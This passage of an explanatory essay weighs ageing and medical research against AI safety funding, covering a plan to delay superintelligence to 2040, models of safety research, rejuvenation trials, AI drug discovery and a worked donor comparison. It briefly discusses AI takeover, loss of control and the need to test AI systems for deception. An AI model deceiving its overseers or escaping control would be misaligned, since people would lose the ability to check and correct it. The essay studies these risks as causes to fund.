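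AI could also lead to human extinction without anything taking humanity's place. For example, someone might use AI to design a virus that killed everyone before AIs could run power stations and factories by themselves.

### A delay until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The group set out its plan in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

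The two governments agree to track AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that developers keep building stronger AI, up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, development stops at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

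Much of the medical benefit could arrive before superintelligence does. Alexander imagines cures for cancer by 2035, and thinks that if researchers needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, they would probably have cured ageing by then. If so, a delay would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's model implies. Bostrom is less hopeful about quick gains from weaker AI, because new treatments need long trials and take time to spread worldwide. But a superintelligence's cures might face some of the same delays, so many of the people who die during a delay might have died without it too.

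Without any early cures, about 620 million people would die during the ten-year delay. To save that many lives on average, the plan would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about eight percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, reported by Gan, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75% if development continues at full speed. If losing control meant extinction, the plan would need to remove only about a tenth of that risk. But if the risk were the superforecasters' 0.38%, even removing all of it would not justify the delay for people alive now. On an impersonal view, removing a 0.38% risk would be worth 38,000 years of present world welfare in the million-year example, while ten years of lost progress would be worth about 90.

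Alexander also gives reasons not to wait much longer. The agreement could break down, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI with them after a decade or more. As chips and algorithms improve, small groups could eventually do what now takes an enormous data centre.

Supporters of faster AI have criticised the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying progress too much. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Other critics want a halt of more than 25 years, partly because they doubt that alignment research can succeed sooner. Some also fear that controls on large data centres would fail if someone learned to train a dangerous AI on modest hardware. The group replied by accepting that a longer halt might be better than its plan.

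### Limiting both danger and delay

Governments might want to promise both that AI development will stay below a certain level of danger and that it will not fall too far behind. Gan examines whether they can keep both promises. In his model, a regulator limits the chance of catastrophe to about 1% a month and allows each stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late. The delay is limited because a rival might need only about a year to catch up.

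In the model, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. That would leave about 13 of the 30 available months for developing the AI itself.

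Gan suggests doing the safety research first. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts development a year late, it can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research. Safety work may become more productive later, as Bostrom expects, but a late pause can't undo danger that people have already faced.

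The table compares full-speed development with two versions of this plan. The first assumes that safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, and the second uses Gan's main estimate.

| Plan | Time spent on safety first | Chance of catastrophe | Value lost to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | None |
| Safety first, with less productive research | 12 months | 8% | 13%, including all services for the first two years |
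| Safety first, on Gan's main estimate | 7.5 months | Within the monthly limit | 4.1% |

If the first plan worked as described, people alive today would have good reason to accept it. About 0.8% of the population would die during a year's delay, but the chance of catastrophe would fall by 67 percentage points. However, Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan could keep both the delay and the danger as low as promised, and governments would have to accept more of one or the other.

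## Research on ageing

Much of the case for hurrying superintelligence rests on the hope that it would stop ageing. If human researchers could stop ageing without it, people alive today would have less reason to accept the risks of rushing AI.

Most medical research deals with one disease at a time. Ageing researchers try to slow or reverse processes, such as DNA damage and the loss of healthy stem cells, that make cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other diseases more likely as people grow older. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds unconventional medical research, cites figures showing that about 80% of Americans over 65 have two or more chronic conditions. Someone who survives one of them may soon die of another, so a treatment that delayed them all could add more years of life than a cure for any single one.

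### Where the research stands in 2026

No treatment for ageing has yet passed rigorous trials and won approval, according to *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026). Drugs and strict diets have extended the lifespans of laboratory animals, in some cases more than doubling them, but nobody has shown the same in people.

One approach is to test drugs that doctors already prescribe for other conditions. A team in San Antonio plans a Phase 3 trial to see whether three of them slow physical and mental decline in healthy people in their 60s. The drugs are the immunosuppressant rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide, and an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of diabetes drug. ARPA-H is paying for the trial through its PROSPR programme, which will spend up to $144 million on seven teams over five years.

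A more ambitious approach is to make old cells behave like young ones. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for showing that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A cell that returns completely to that state loses its function and can form a tumour, so Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, switches on only three of the genes, for a limited time. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) describes how a virus carries these genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain, where they are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic.

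The first patient, a man in his early 70s with glaucoma, received the injection in April, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). By October three people had received it. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. An independent safety board has approved tripling the dose for the next patients, according to 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026).

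Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, and ageing research has a long history of false hopes. In 1889 the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard injected himself with an extract of animal testicles and felt much stronger. Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, notes that the extract contained about a ten-thousandth of the testosterone needed to have any effect. Even if the eye treatment succeeds, it will treat only one disease. Life Biosciences' chief scientific officer told Ledford that the company was not trying to rejuvenate the whole body "at this point in time".

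Time is another obstacle, because a trial that measured lifespan would take decades. Researchers are therefore looking for a biomarker, a measurement that tracks ageing and predicts later health. Candidates include chemical marks on DNA and walking speed. ARPA-H hopes a good biomarker would let trials finish in one to three years. But a biomarker can mislead, as early signs of benefit can in the FDA's accelerated approvals. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of a lung-disease drug in which patients looked biologically younger on six protein-based "ageing clocks". The drug may have slowed their ageing or only treated their lungs.

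Drug-approval reform could help ageing research, since the FDA normally assesses treatments for a particular disease and does not count ageing as one. About ten years ago, researchers proposed a way around this problem, a trial testing whether the diabetes drug metformin delayed several diseases at once. The trial never started for lack of money. Private investors have put $3 billion into a single company, Altos Labs, about 20 times PROSPR's whole budget. A donor could probably achieve more by funding trials of cheap existing drugs, which companies have little to gain from testing, than by adding to that private investment.

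The direct benefits of ageing research are again small in the long-run calculation. Suppose researchers find a treatment that adds five healthy years to the average life. Bringing it forward by a year would help at most the 62 million people who would otherwise have died that year, and their extra years would be worth about 14 days of present world welfare. The research could matter much more to a longtermist if longer lives changed how people behave.

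### Living to see the future

People who expected to live for centuries would have a selfish reason to care about distant dangers. At the constant death rates Bostrom uses, someone with an average of 40 years left has an 8% chance of being alive in a century, while someone with an average of 1,400 years left has a 93% chance. The second person also has 35 times as many years to lose if a catastrophe happens tomorrow.

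But people who discounted later years at 3% would still give little weight to a danger a century away, even if they expected to live to see it. Self-interest is also much narrower than longtermism, because even a life of 1,400 years covers little more than a thousandth of a million-year future. Long-lived people would have a selfish reason to prevent extinction in the next few centuries, which would also protect later generations, but no selfish reason to make sacrifices for those generations.

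Nobody has ever expected to live for centuries, so the evidence is indirect. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less. This suggests that people still value their own future late in life, but not that they care what happens after they die. Comparing the attitudes of young and old people today can't settle the question either, because old people have more experience but less time left, whereas life extension would give people more of each.

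### Longer careers and slower changes of mind

Longer lives would also keep experienced scientists at work. Someone who trains until 30 and retires at 65 does 35 years of research. If they stayed healthy and worked until 100, they would do 70 years with the same training.

Work done in the extra years might be less original. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors who remained active still published about three papers a year after 50. But from about age 40, they cited steadily older papers, which suggests that they followed new research less closely.

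Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, looked at which scientists stay original. They used a measure of disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper instead of the earlier work it built on. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with career age. It stayed higher throughout for those who kept moving into new fields. Lin and colleagues measured this movement with the formula

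*F* ∝ *N*^*β*

where *F* is the number of fields a scientist has worked in, *N* is the number of papers, and a higher *β* means more movement. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a *β* of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers brought about 65% more fields. For a specialist physicist with a *β* of 0.23, it brought 17% more.

The scientists who changed fields most were about as likely to write a disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were at the start of theirs. They also published less, and their share of the profession has been falling. The study can't show that changing fields keeps people original, since original people may be more inclined to change fields. But it suggests that a medicine that restored a specialist's youthful health would not by itself restore a newcomer's openness to ideas.

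Long careers could also hold back other researchers. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) cites a 2019 study by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, which linked the deaths of elite scientists to changes in which work researchers cited. After an elite scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) found in a computer simulation that replacing older scientists with less committed newcomers helped a better theory win, provided that experimenters trusted their own results enough.

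Scientists' resistance to new ideas may come more from power than from age. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how computer scientists responded to the rise of deep learning, argues that resistance often depends on the position and influence of established researchers. If so, universities and funders could reduce the harm by limiting how long anyone edits a journal or controls grants. Scientists could then have century-long careers without directing other people's research for that whole time.

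Even if longer careers sped up science, they would also speed up dangerous research, so a longtermist could not assume the effect was good.

### A route to long life without superintelligence

The third claim bears most directly on AI risk. A developer who expects to die within a few decades may see superintelligence as a gamble that risks little and could add centuries to their life. If medicine offered those centuries without the gamble, developers would have more to lose by hurrying. Investors might also become more cautious, and politicians might regulate AI more strictly.

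The table uses Bostrom's models to test the effect of changing how long people expect to live without a successful launch. It keeps his figure of 1,400 years of life after one. The last three columns use his formula for the best time to launch, with no discount and with safety work that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year.

| Years of life expected without superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Risk at which to stop waiting and launch | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
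|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 50 | 96% | 27% | none | 12 years |
| 100 | 93% | 15% | 5.4 years | 23 years |
| 400 | 71% | 3.3% | 35 years | 53 years |

If the choice is between launching now and never launching, even people with 100 years of ordinary life ahead of them would be better off accepting a risk of up to 93%. Longer lives have more effect on how long people should wait than on whether they should launch at all. But even ten extra years, a remarkable achievement for medicine, would lengthen the best wait by only about three years if the starting risk is 50%, and not at all if it is 20%. Medicine would have to add many decades of life, or centuries, to justify a delay of several decades.

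People would also have to expect the gains before the decision on AI, though Bostrom points out that the gains need not have arrived by then. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to the usual risk of death for five years and about a tenth of it for the other 45. Their total risk would be like that of waiting less than ten years today.

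Nobody can be that confident now. The first phase of the eye trial alone may last up to five years, while in the AI Futures Project's scenario superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene. Ageing research could influence the decision only if superintelligence arrived much later than 2030, or if governments had already agreed on a delay.

A breakthrough might also change the best plan less than the table suggests. In another of Bostrom's models, deaths fall to the post-launch rate as soon as developers have a system ready to deploy. The best pauses become longer, "but not dramatically so", because safety work makes most of its progress early and people discount later years by 3%. A breakthrough could even strengthen the case for speed on grounds of fairness. People too old or ill to survive until the treatment arrived would be worse off than everyone else, and an early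 launch might be their only chance.

### What moves AI developers

Some leaders of AI companies are interested in extending human life. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested in the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences in 2022, and Google's co-founder Larry Page backed a similar venture, Calico, in 2013. But these investments don't show that longevity is why they build AI. Both men's companies kept developing AI while the research was under way, though this is weak evidence about their motives because no treatment has succeeded yet.

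Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence as other reasons to hurry. He also thinks intense competition now drives the investment that determines how soon advanced AI arrives. Company leaders who no longer needed AI for their health would still want the profits and fear their rivals. Many AI researchers are also young and can already expect over 40 more years of life, so on Bostrom's reasoning they have less cause to hurry than the average person. Asking developers whether a credible treatment for ageing would change their plans would be an easy first step.

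Success in ageing research could also speed up AI development, because longer careers would keep experienced AI developers at work. AI safety is a younger field, so at first longer careers would probably retain more people who build AI than people who work on making it safe.

As a rough calculation, suppose $1 billion of ageing research has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a breakthrough in time, the breakthrough has a one-in-100 chance of leading to a delay, and the delay lowers existential risk by one percentage point. The expected reduction in existential risk is then one in ten million. The whole future in the million-year example is worth 10 million years of present world welfare, so the reduction is worth one such year. That is far more than the 14 days from an earlier treatment, but much less than the 15 years that the same sum might achieve in AI risk work after allowing for the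 field's recent growth. All three inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out any harm a breakthrough could do.

### Values and rulers that last

If people lived for 1,400 years on average and the population stayed the same size, 93% of those alive today would still be alive in a century. They would have an interest in the future, but the population would turn over very slowly. Societies change their moral views partly because people change their minds and partly because new generations grow up with different views, and life extension would weaken the second process. This would protect both good and bad values, but it would make moral mistakes harder to correct.

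Rulers have long wanted to extend their lives. Bozrova writes that China's first emperor took mercury and that six other Chinese rulers died from an "elixir of immortality". She also lists an anti-ageing programme under Vladimir Putin among current efforts. Death has often ended dictatorships that nothing else could end, so an effective anti-ageing treatment might keep some dictators in power much longer.

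Medicine that slows ageing would extend a dictator's rule by more if little else could remove him. Suppose a dictator has a 2.5% chance each year of dying naturally and a 4% chance of losing power in some other way, such as a coup. He can expect to rule for about 15 more years. If medicine cut his yearly risk of death to 0.07%, he could expect about 25. If AI surveillance had already reduced the 4% risk to 0.1%, the same medicine would extend his expected rule from 38 years to more than 580.

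Life extension adds most to the danger of a lasting dictatorship when AI can suppress opposition but cannot yet govern in the ruler's place. Once a dictator can hand power to an AI with the same aims, his death no longer ends the regime, so extending his life matters less.

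## Medical research and drug trials once AI does much of the science

Ageing research can influence decisions about AI only if it succeeds before superintelligence arrives. Other medical research may face a similar deadline, because AI could soon do much of the science. Suppose a team starts work this year on a dementia drug that would reach patients in the 2040s. If AI could do all the laboratory research in a few weeks in 2030, the team's work would get the drug to patients little or no sooner.

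The undercutting argument is that AI will overtake any research that takes decades to pay off, so there is little point in funding that research now. This is separate from the claim that AI risk work does more good per dollar. A donor could think medicine is the better cause and still conclude that much of this year's medical research will be wasted.

### How much of a head start survives

The benefit of a research project is how much sooner its cure arrives than it would have otherwise. AI brings forward the date the cure would have arrived without the project. Under the table's assumptions, AI can find any of these cures in 2030 and trials then take eight years, so a cure found by AI reaches patients in 2038.

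| Cure arrives with the project | Cure arrives without the project or AI | Years gained if AI never finds it | Years gained if AI delivers it in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | 10 | 8 |
| 2035 | 2045 | 10 | 3 |
| 2046 | 2056 | 10 | 0 |

The long-run value of medical progress shrinks even more. On the assumptions used earlier, bringing all of medicine forward by a year is worth 3 years of present world welfare if medicine stays a year ahead of where it would have been. If AI erases that lead in 2038, when better medicine has made life perhaps 5% better than now, Ord's formula for a temporary lead gives only 18 days.

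Clancy's model of science already includes a version of this argument, since he assumes a 1.6% chance each year that AI transforms society and makes earlier research irrelevant. At that rate, research that takes 20 years to produce benefits has a 72% chance of doing so in time. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would have a 12% chance, while research that takes five years would still have a 59% chance. Research with Clancy's average lag of 74 years would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance.

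No cure will matter if AI kills everyone, as some people point out, but this possibility removes only a small part of medicine's value unless the risk is very high. At Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI, benefits that arrive after the danger has passed keep at least 90% of their value.

### When capable AI might arrive

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects it within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

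Both men helped to found a company that builds these systems, so they are well informed but may also be too optimistic. Forecasters without that interest have underestimated recent progress in AI. Neither forecast gives a date for AI making today's medical research redundant, which could come later than AI matching people at most mental tasks, because experiments may still have to wait for cells to grow.

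*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains the best-known prediction about medicine: that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years start once AI is powerful enough, so events up to late 2026 can't refute the prediction. Anthropic's current projects are more modest. Fortune (2026) reports that the essay inspired Jonah Cool, who runs the company's life sciences partnerships. Two of those partners, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, are using AI agents for the analysis, annotation and coordination that can stretch a research project into years.

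### What AI does in medicine in late 2026

AI is already very good at diagnosis, at least in studies. In October, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of clinical experts. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system first chooses what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests and revises its possible diagnoses as results come in. Most medical AI models instead receive all the information at once.

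Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. A cheaper version of the system scored 81% on the hard cases.

These were simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the doctors worked alone, whereas hospitals often refer difficult cases to specialist teams. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date. If the system does as well there, it could help people through medicines that already exist.

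AI-designed medicines are further from patients. The most advanced example is rentosertib, the drug whose effect on "ageing clocks" the previous section described. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs (TechSpot, *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger*, 2026). The ageing-clock results came from a Phase 2a trial. In September the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI. So two years after Amodei's essay, the large trial that will show whether this drug works has only just begun. Vaccines may move faster. In June researchers announced that they had successfully tested an AI-designed vaccine in people, which *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*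 (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes as a world first.

AI's contribution to basic biology is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown but whose properties resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

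Several biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the enzyme was already known, and the agents had noticed a new repeating pattern around it. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the same pattern. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denies that its lab learned of the pattern from those conversations.

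Harrington's point matters more here than the dispute over credit. The agents did useful work by cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few in less than a day, but somebody must now do the experiments.

Protein design gives clearer evidence of speed, because a laboratory can quickly check whether a designed protein sticks to its target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that, on one target, 40% of the designs from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model worked, compared with 3.7% of those that people had entered in an earlier competition. Another model designed 12 proteins that stick to the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, a molecule involved in inflammation, so researchers can test the same protein in animals before trying it in people. But sticking to a target is only an early step in making a medicine.

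Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas "where verification is relatively fast", such as mathematics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls slow verification "the new validation bottleneck in science" in its subtitle.

### Instant discovery, slow trials

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and review. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall from 12 years to 8. Reducing it further would require faster testing or review.

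This makes trial reform more valuable relative to better laboratory methods. Today, a laboratory method that halves discovery time brings each drug forward by two years, but it saves no time once discovery is instant. A reform that shortens trials by two years still brings each drug forward by that much, which is then a quarter of the total wait instead of a sixth. It would probably also apply to more drugs, since AI would supply more candidates to test.

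Trials would also become scarcer relative to demand. At an average of $282 million each, a hundred extra Phase 3 trials would cost about $28 billion and would compete for the same patients and hospitals. Making trials cheaper would therefore be more valuable than it is now, as would the FDA's efforts to start first trials sooner.

Faster regulation can't fix a badly designed trial. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, said of the government's plan to speed up early trials that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success". *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports his view that companies often fall short on trial design. AI might help by predicting which designs are likely to give a clear answer.

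AI could do a lot of good by choosing better drug candidates, even if no trial became shorter. If AI raised the success rate from 10% today to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

Better candidates would also justify a lower approval bar. Montazerhodjat and Lo's model is based on the assumption that half of the drugs tested work, and its threshold for pancreatic cancer gives an ineffective drug a 28% chance of passing. If four in five worked, that chance would rise to nearly 50% for a trial of the same size, but only about a tenth of the approved drugs would be ineffective, compared with 22% before. If AI instead gave regulators a large number of plausible candidates and few worked, the bar should rise. Reformers who want weaker evidence requirements because of AI therefore need to show that its candidates succeed more often.

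### Does biology set the pace?

Sceptics doubt that AI can speed up medicine nearly as much as it has programming or mathematics. Language models learned from billions of examples of text, but there is no comparable dataset of what happens inside human bodies over a lifetime, and privacy law makes it hard to build one. Models also improved because people could judge their answers within seconds. A drug's side effects may take years to appear, and more intelligent AI would not make them appear sooner.

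Even existing data can be hard to use. Anthropic describes AI agents that lack a reliable way to search biological databases, where small mistakes can ruin a result. For example, an agent that takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome may draw conclusions about the wrong piece of DNA.

Optimists expect AI to generate much of the missing data. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests protein designs, describes a loop in which AI plans a project and designs thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory tests them, and the AI learns from the results. A sufficiently capable AI might run vast numbers of experiments on human tissue, or simulate parts of the body well enough to rule out most failures in advance. The loop already works for proteins in a test tube, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict a drug's effects on a patient over ten years.

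Better prediction could still make trials smaller. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's average effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Suppose a drug helps one patient in four, and AI can identify those patients in advance. The average effect among them is four times the average among all patients, so a trial limited to them needs a sixteenth as many people. Researchers would have to screen four people for each one they enrolled, but they would still screen only a quarter as many people as they would enroll in a trial open to all patients.

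Smaller trials save less time than these numbers suggest. Suppose a trial spends two years recruiting patients and three years following them. With a quarter as many patients, recruitment takes about six months and the whole trial takes three and a half years instead of five. To shorten the follow-up, researchers need a reliable biomarker, and proving that one is reliable usually takes a long trial. The gains should therefore come sooner for drugs that treat infections and fast-growing cancers than for drugs that prevent dementia.

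Amodei's prediction would require much faster trials if each generation of drugs had to wait for the results of the last. At 12 years a generation, a century of drug development contains about eight generations. Fitting eight into ten years would leave 15 months for each, including trials. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 11 months, so this is possible, but that was an emergency programme with billions of dollars in funding, and the disease was so common that the trial produced results quickly. Progress could be faster if researchers built on early results without waiting for approval, as they often do now.

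### Which medical work is urgent

The undercutting argument has little force against work that helps people soon. A treated bednet lasts about three years, so its benefits will come before AI could plausibly replace it. The same is true of getting existing medicines to patients who lack them. Patients also often go untreated for reasons other than a shortage of discoveries. Excellent HIV drugs exist, but patients go without treatment when governments cut the programmes that deliver them.

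Some long-term research is urgent because AI can't shorten the time it takes. If researchers begin following a group of healthy people now, they will have ten years of data in 2036, rather than in 2040 if they wait for better AI in 2030. Such data may also be what AI most needs, much as AlphaFold2 depended on decades of work on the Protein Data Bank.

Changing trial rules takes years too. The law on FDA user fees is due for renewal in 2027, and the next renewal would normally come five years later. If reformers miss this chance, AI's first large wave of drug candidates may enter the old system. Trial networks and factories also need to be in place before the candidates arrive.

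Pandemic defence becomes more urgent as AI improves, because attackers can use AI too. Malaria research has no such opponent, although the parasites may evolve resistance to a new drug. If AI lets people build a weapon without expert knowledge, controls on the materials they need will matter more.

Early laboratory research on drugs for the 2040s is the easiest to postpone, especially searches for new compounds and protein designs, where AI is improving fastest. If AI later made each dollar ten times as productive, a donor who saved the money could buy far more research with it, which might be well worth a delay of a few years. But stopping altogether would be a mistake, because forecasts of AI progress may be wrong, and laboratories that close lose the people who would run AI's experiments.

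AI will also redo some AI safety research, so the undercutting argument applies there too. A donor might reasonably save some money until AI can do alignment research well. But waiting is riskier for safety research, because a safety method that arrives after an AI takeover may help nobody, while a cure that arrives five years late still helps every later patient. If there is an even chance that a takeover comes before the donor spends the savings, later research must do more than twice as much good per dollar for saving to be the better choice.

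People also need to do some of this work before they can rely on AI for the rest. To check AI's results, they will first need tests for deception and ways to monitor AI systems that do research. Work on international AI agreements also has to start early, because governments may need years to negotiate them even if AI can draft the text quickly.

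## How to compare the two causes, with a worked example

A donor can compare a medical project with an AI project by measuring both in years of present world welfare. With eight billion people alive, a single day of present world welfare is worth about 22 million years of healthy life. The comparison takes seven steps:

1. Fix the budget, so that both options cost the same.
2. Estimate what would happen without the money. Another donor might pay for the project anyway, or another team might get the same result a few years later.
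3. List each option's effects on the health of people alive now, on the date of later progress, and on existential risk.
4. Multiply each effect by its probability and convert it to years of present world welfare.
5. Calculate the break-even risk reduction, the cut in existential risk at which the AI project is worth as much as the medical one.
6. Judge whether the AI project is likely to achieve that cut.
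7. Change the inputs one at a time to see which changes reverse the result.

The break-even figure comes before any estimate of the AI project's effect because it is much easier to calculate.

### A drug-approval campaign and an AI grant

Suppose a donor has $100 million, enough for a campaign to speed up drug approval or for a large grant to AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving recently approved an even larger AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research.

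The example uses these assumptions, chosen to show the method:

- The campaign has a 5% chance of bringing medicine forward by half a year, compared with what would have happened without it.
- Medicine is a tenth of all progress. This is more cautious than the earlier examples, in which it was a third.
- Life eventually becomes ten times as good as it is now, and medicine keeps its lead until then.
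- The future lasts a million years, so it is worth 10 million years of present world welfare. Faster progress does not shorten it.

The campaign's expected effect is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 years of progress, or about 22 hours. By Ord's formula, each year gained is worth 9 years of present world welfare, so the campaign is worth 0.0225 such years, or eight days. The break-even is then

0.0225 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 2 in a billion

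If the future lasts only a hundred years, it is worth at most 1,000 years of present world welfare. The AI grant must then cut existential risk by about 2 in 100,000 to match the campaign, which is 10,000 times the earlier requirement.

Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions imply that $1 billion of AI risk work lowers existential risk by one in 100,000. The $100 million AI grant would lower it by about 1.5 in ten million, after allowing for the field's growth since they wrote. That reduction is worth 1.5 years of present world welfare, about 67 times the value of the campaign.

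The grant's value also depends on who else would have funded the research. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $350 million in 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation expects to go from nothing to $250 million. If one of them would have made the same grant, the donor's money in effect pays for whatever that funder supports instead. If that project is half as good as the research, the grant is worth nine months of present world welfare.

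AI risk work may also delay progress. Suppose the grant has a 1% chance of delaying all progress by a month because developers wait for its results. The expected loss is about three days of present world welfare, which barely affects the total.

### Adding the health of people alive now

By Philipson's figures, bringing medical products forward by half a year is worth about $5 trillion, so a 5% chance of doing so is worth $250 billion. At the exchange rate in Clancy's model, $250 billion equals just under three hours of the world's current welfare, or 2.5 million years of healthy life at a cost of $40 each.

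Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets the foundation's bar for health grants at $100 per year of healthy life. On these assumptions, the campaign would easily meet that bar. But some patients who benefit from later drugs are not yet born.

The campaign's eight days already include these three hours, because Ord's formula adds up the benefits at every date. The hours are still worth considering separately because they are an estimate of what the campaign might do for living patients, and because most of that benefit would remain if medicine later lost its lead.

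The AI grant does much less than the campaign for people alive now. If extinction would shorten their lives by 40 years on average, lowering the risk by 1.5 in ten million is worth three minutes of present world welfare. To match the campaign's three hours, the grant would have to lower the risk by about 8 in a million, roughly 3,500 times the long-run break-even.

This result depends on Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%. At 5%, the AI researchers' lower median estimate, the same grant would lower existential risk by 7.5 in a million and help people alive today about as much as the campaign would. So even a donor who doesn't care about the far future needs an estimate of AI risk before choosing.

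### Which input decides

So far we have assumed that the campaign has no effect on existential risk, but faster medicine could raise or lower it slightly. Suppose the campaign brings dangerous discoveries forward in proportion to its effect on all progress. If the superforecasters' estimate of the danger from engineered viruses is right, existential risk then rises by 4 in a billion, and the campaign's value falls from eight days to minus six.

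Now suppose the campaign brings forward only defences, such as vaccines and antivirals, that would remove a tenth of the danger. The risk falls by 4 in a billion, and the campaign is worth 23 days of present world welfare. This case is somewhat more plausible for approval reform, which mainly speeds up trials and does little to help anyone design a virus. On the biosecurity experts' estimate, the same effects would mean a gain or loss of almost six years.

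The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Medical campaign | AI grant | Which is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 1.5 years | AI grant |
| The campaign has a 50% chance of success | 82 days | 1.5 years | AI grant |
| Medicine is a third of progress | 27 days | 1.5 years | AI grant |
| AI erases medicine's lead in 2038, when better medicine has made life 5% better | 11 hours | 1.5 years | AI grant |
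| The campaign speeds up defences, on the biosecurity experts' estimate | 5.8 years | 1.5 years | Campaign |
| The future lasts 10,000 years | 8 days | 5.5 days | Campaign |
| The AI grant achieves a hundredth as much | 8 days | 5.5 days | Campaign |
| The AI grant raises the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it | 8 days | −1.5 years | Campaign |
| Only people alive now count | 3 hours | 3 minutes | Campaign |

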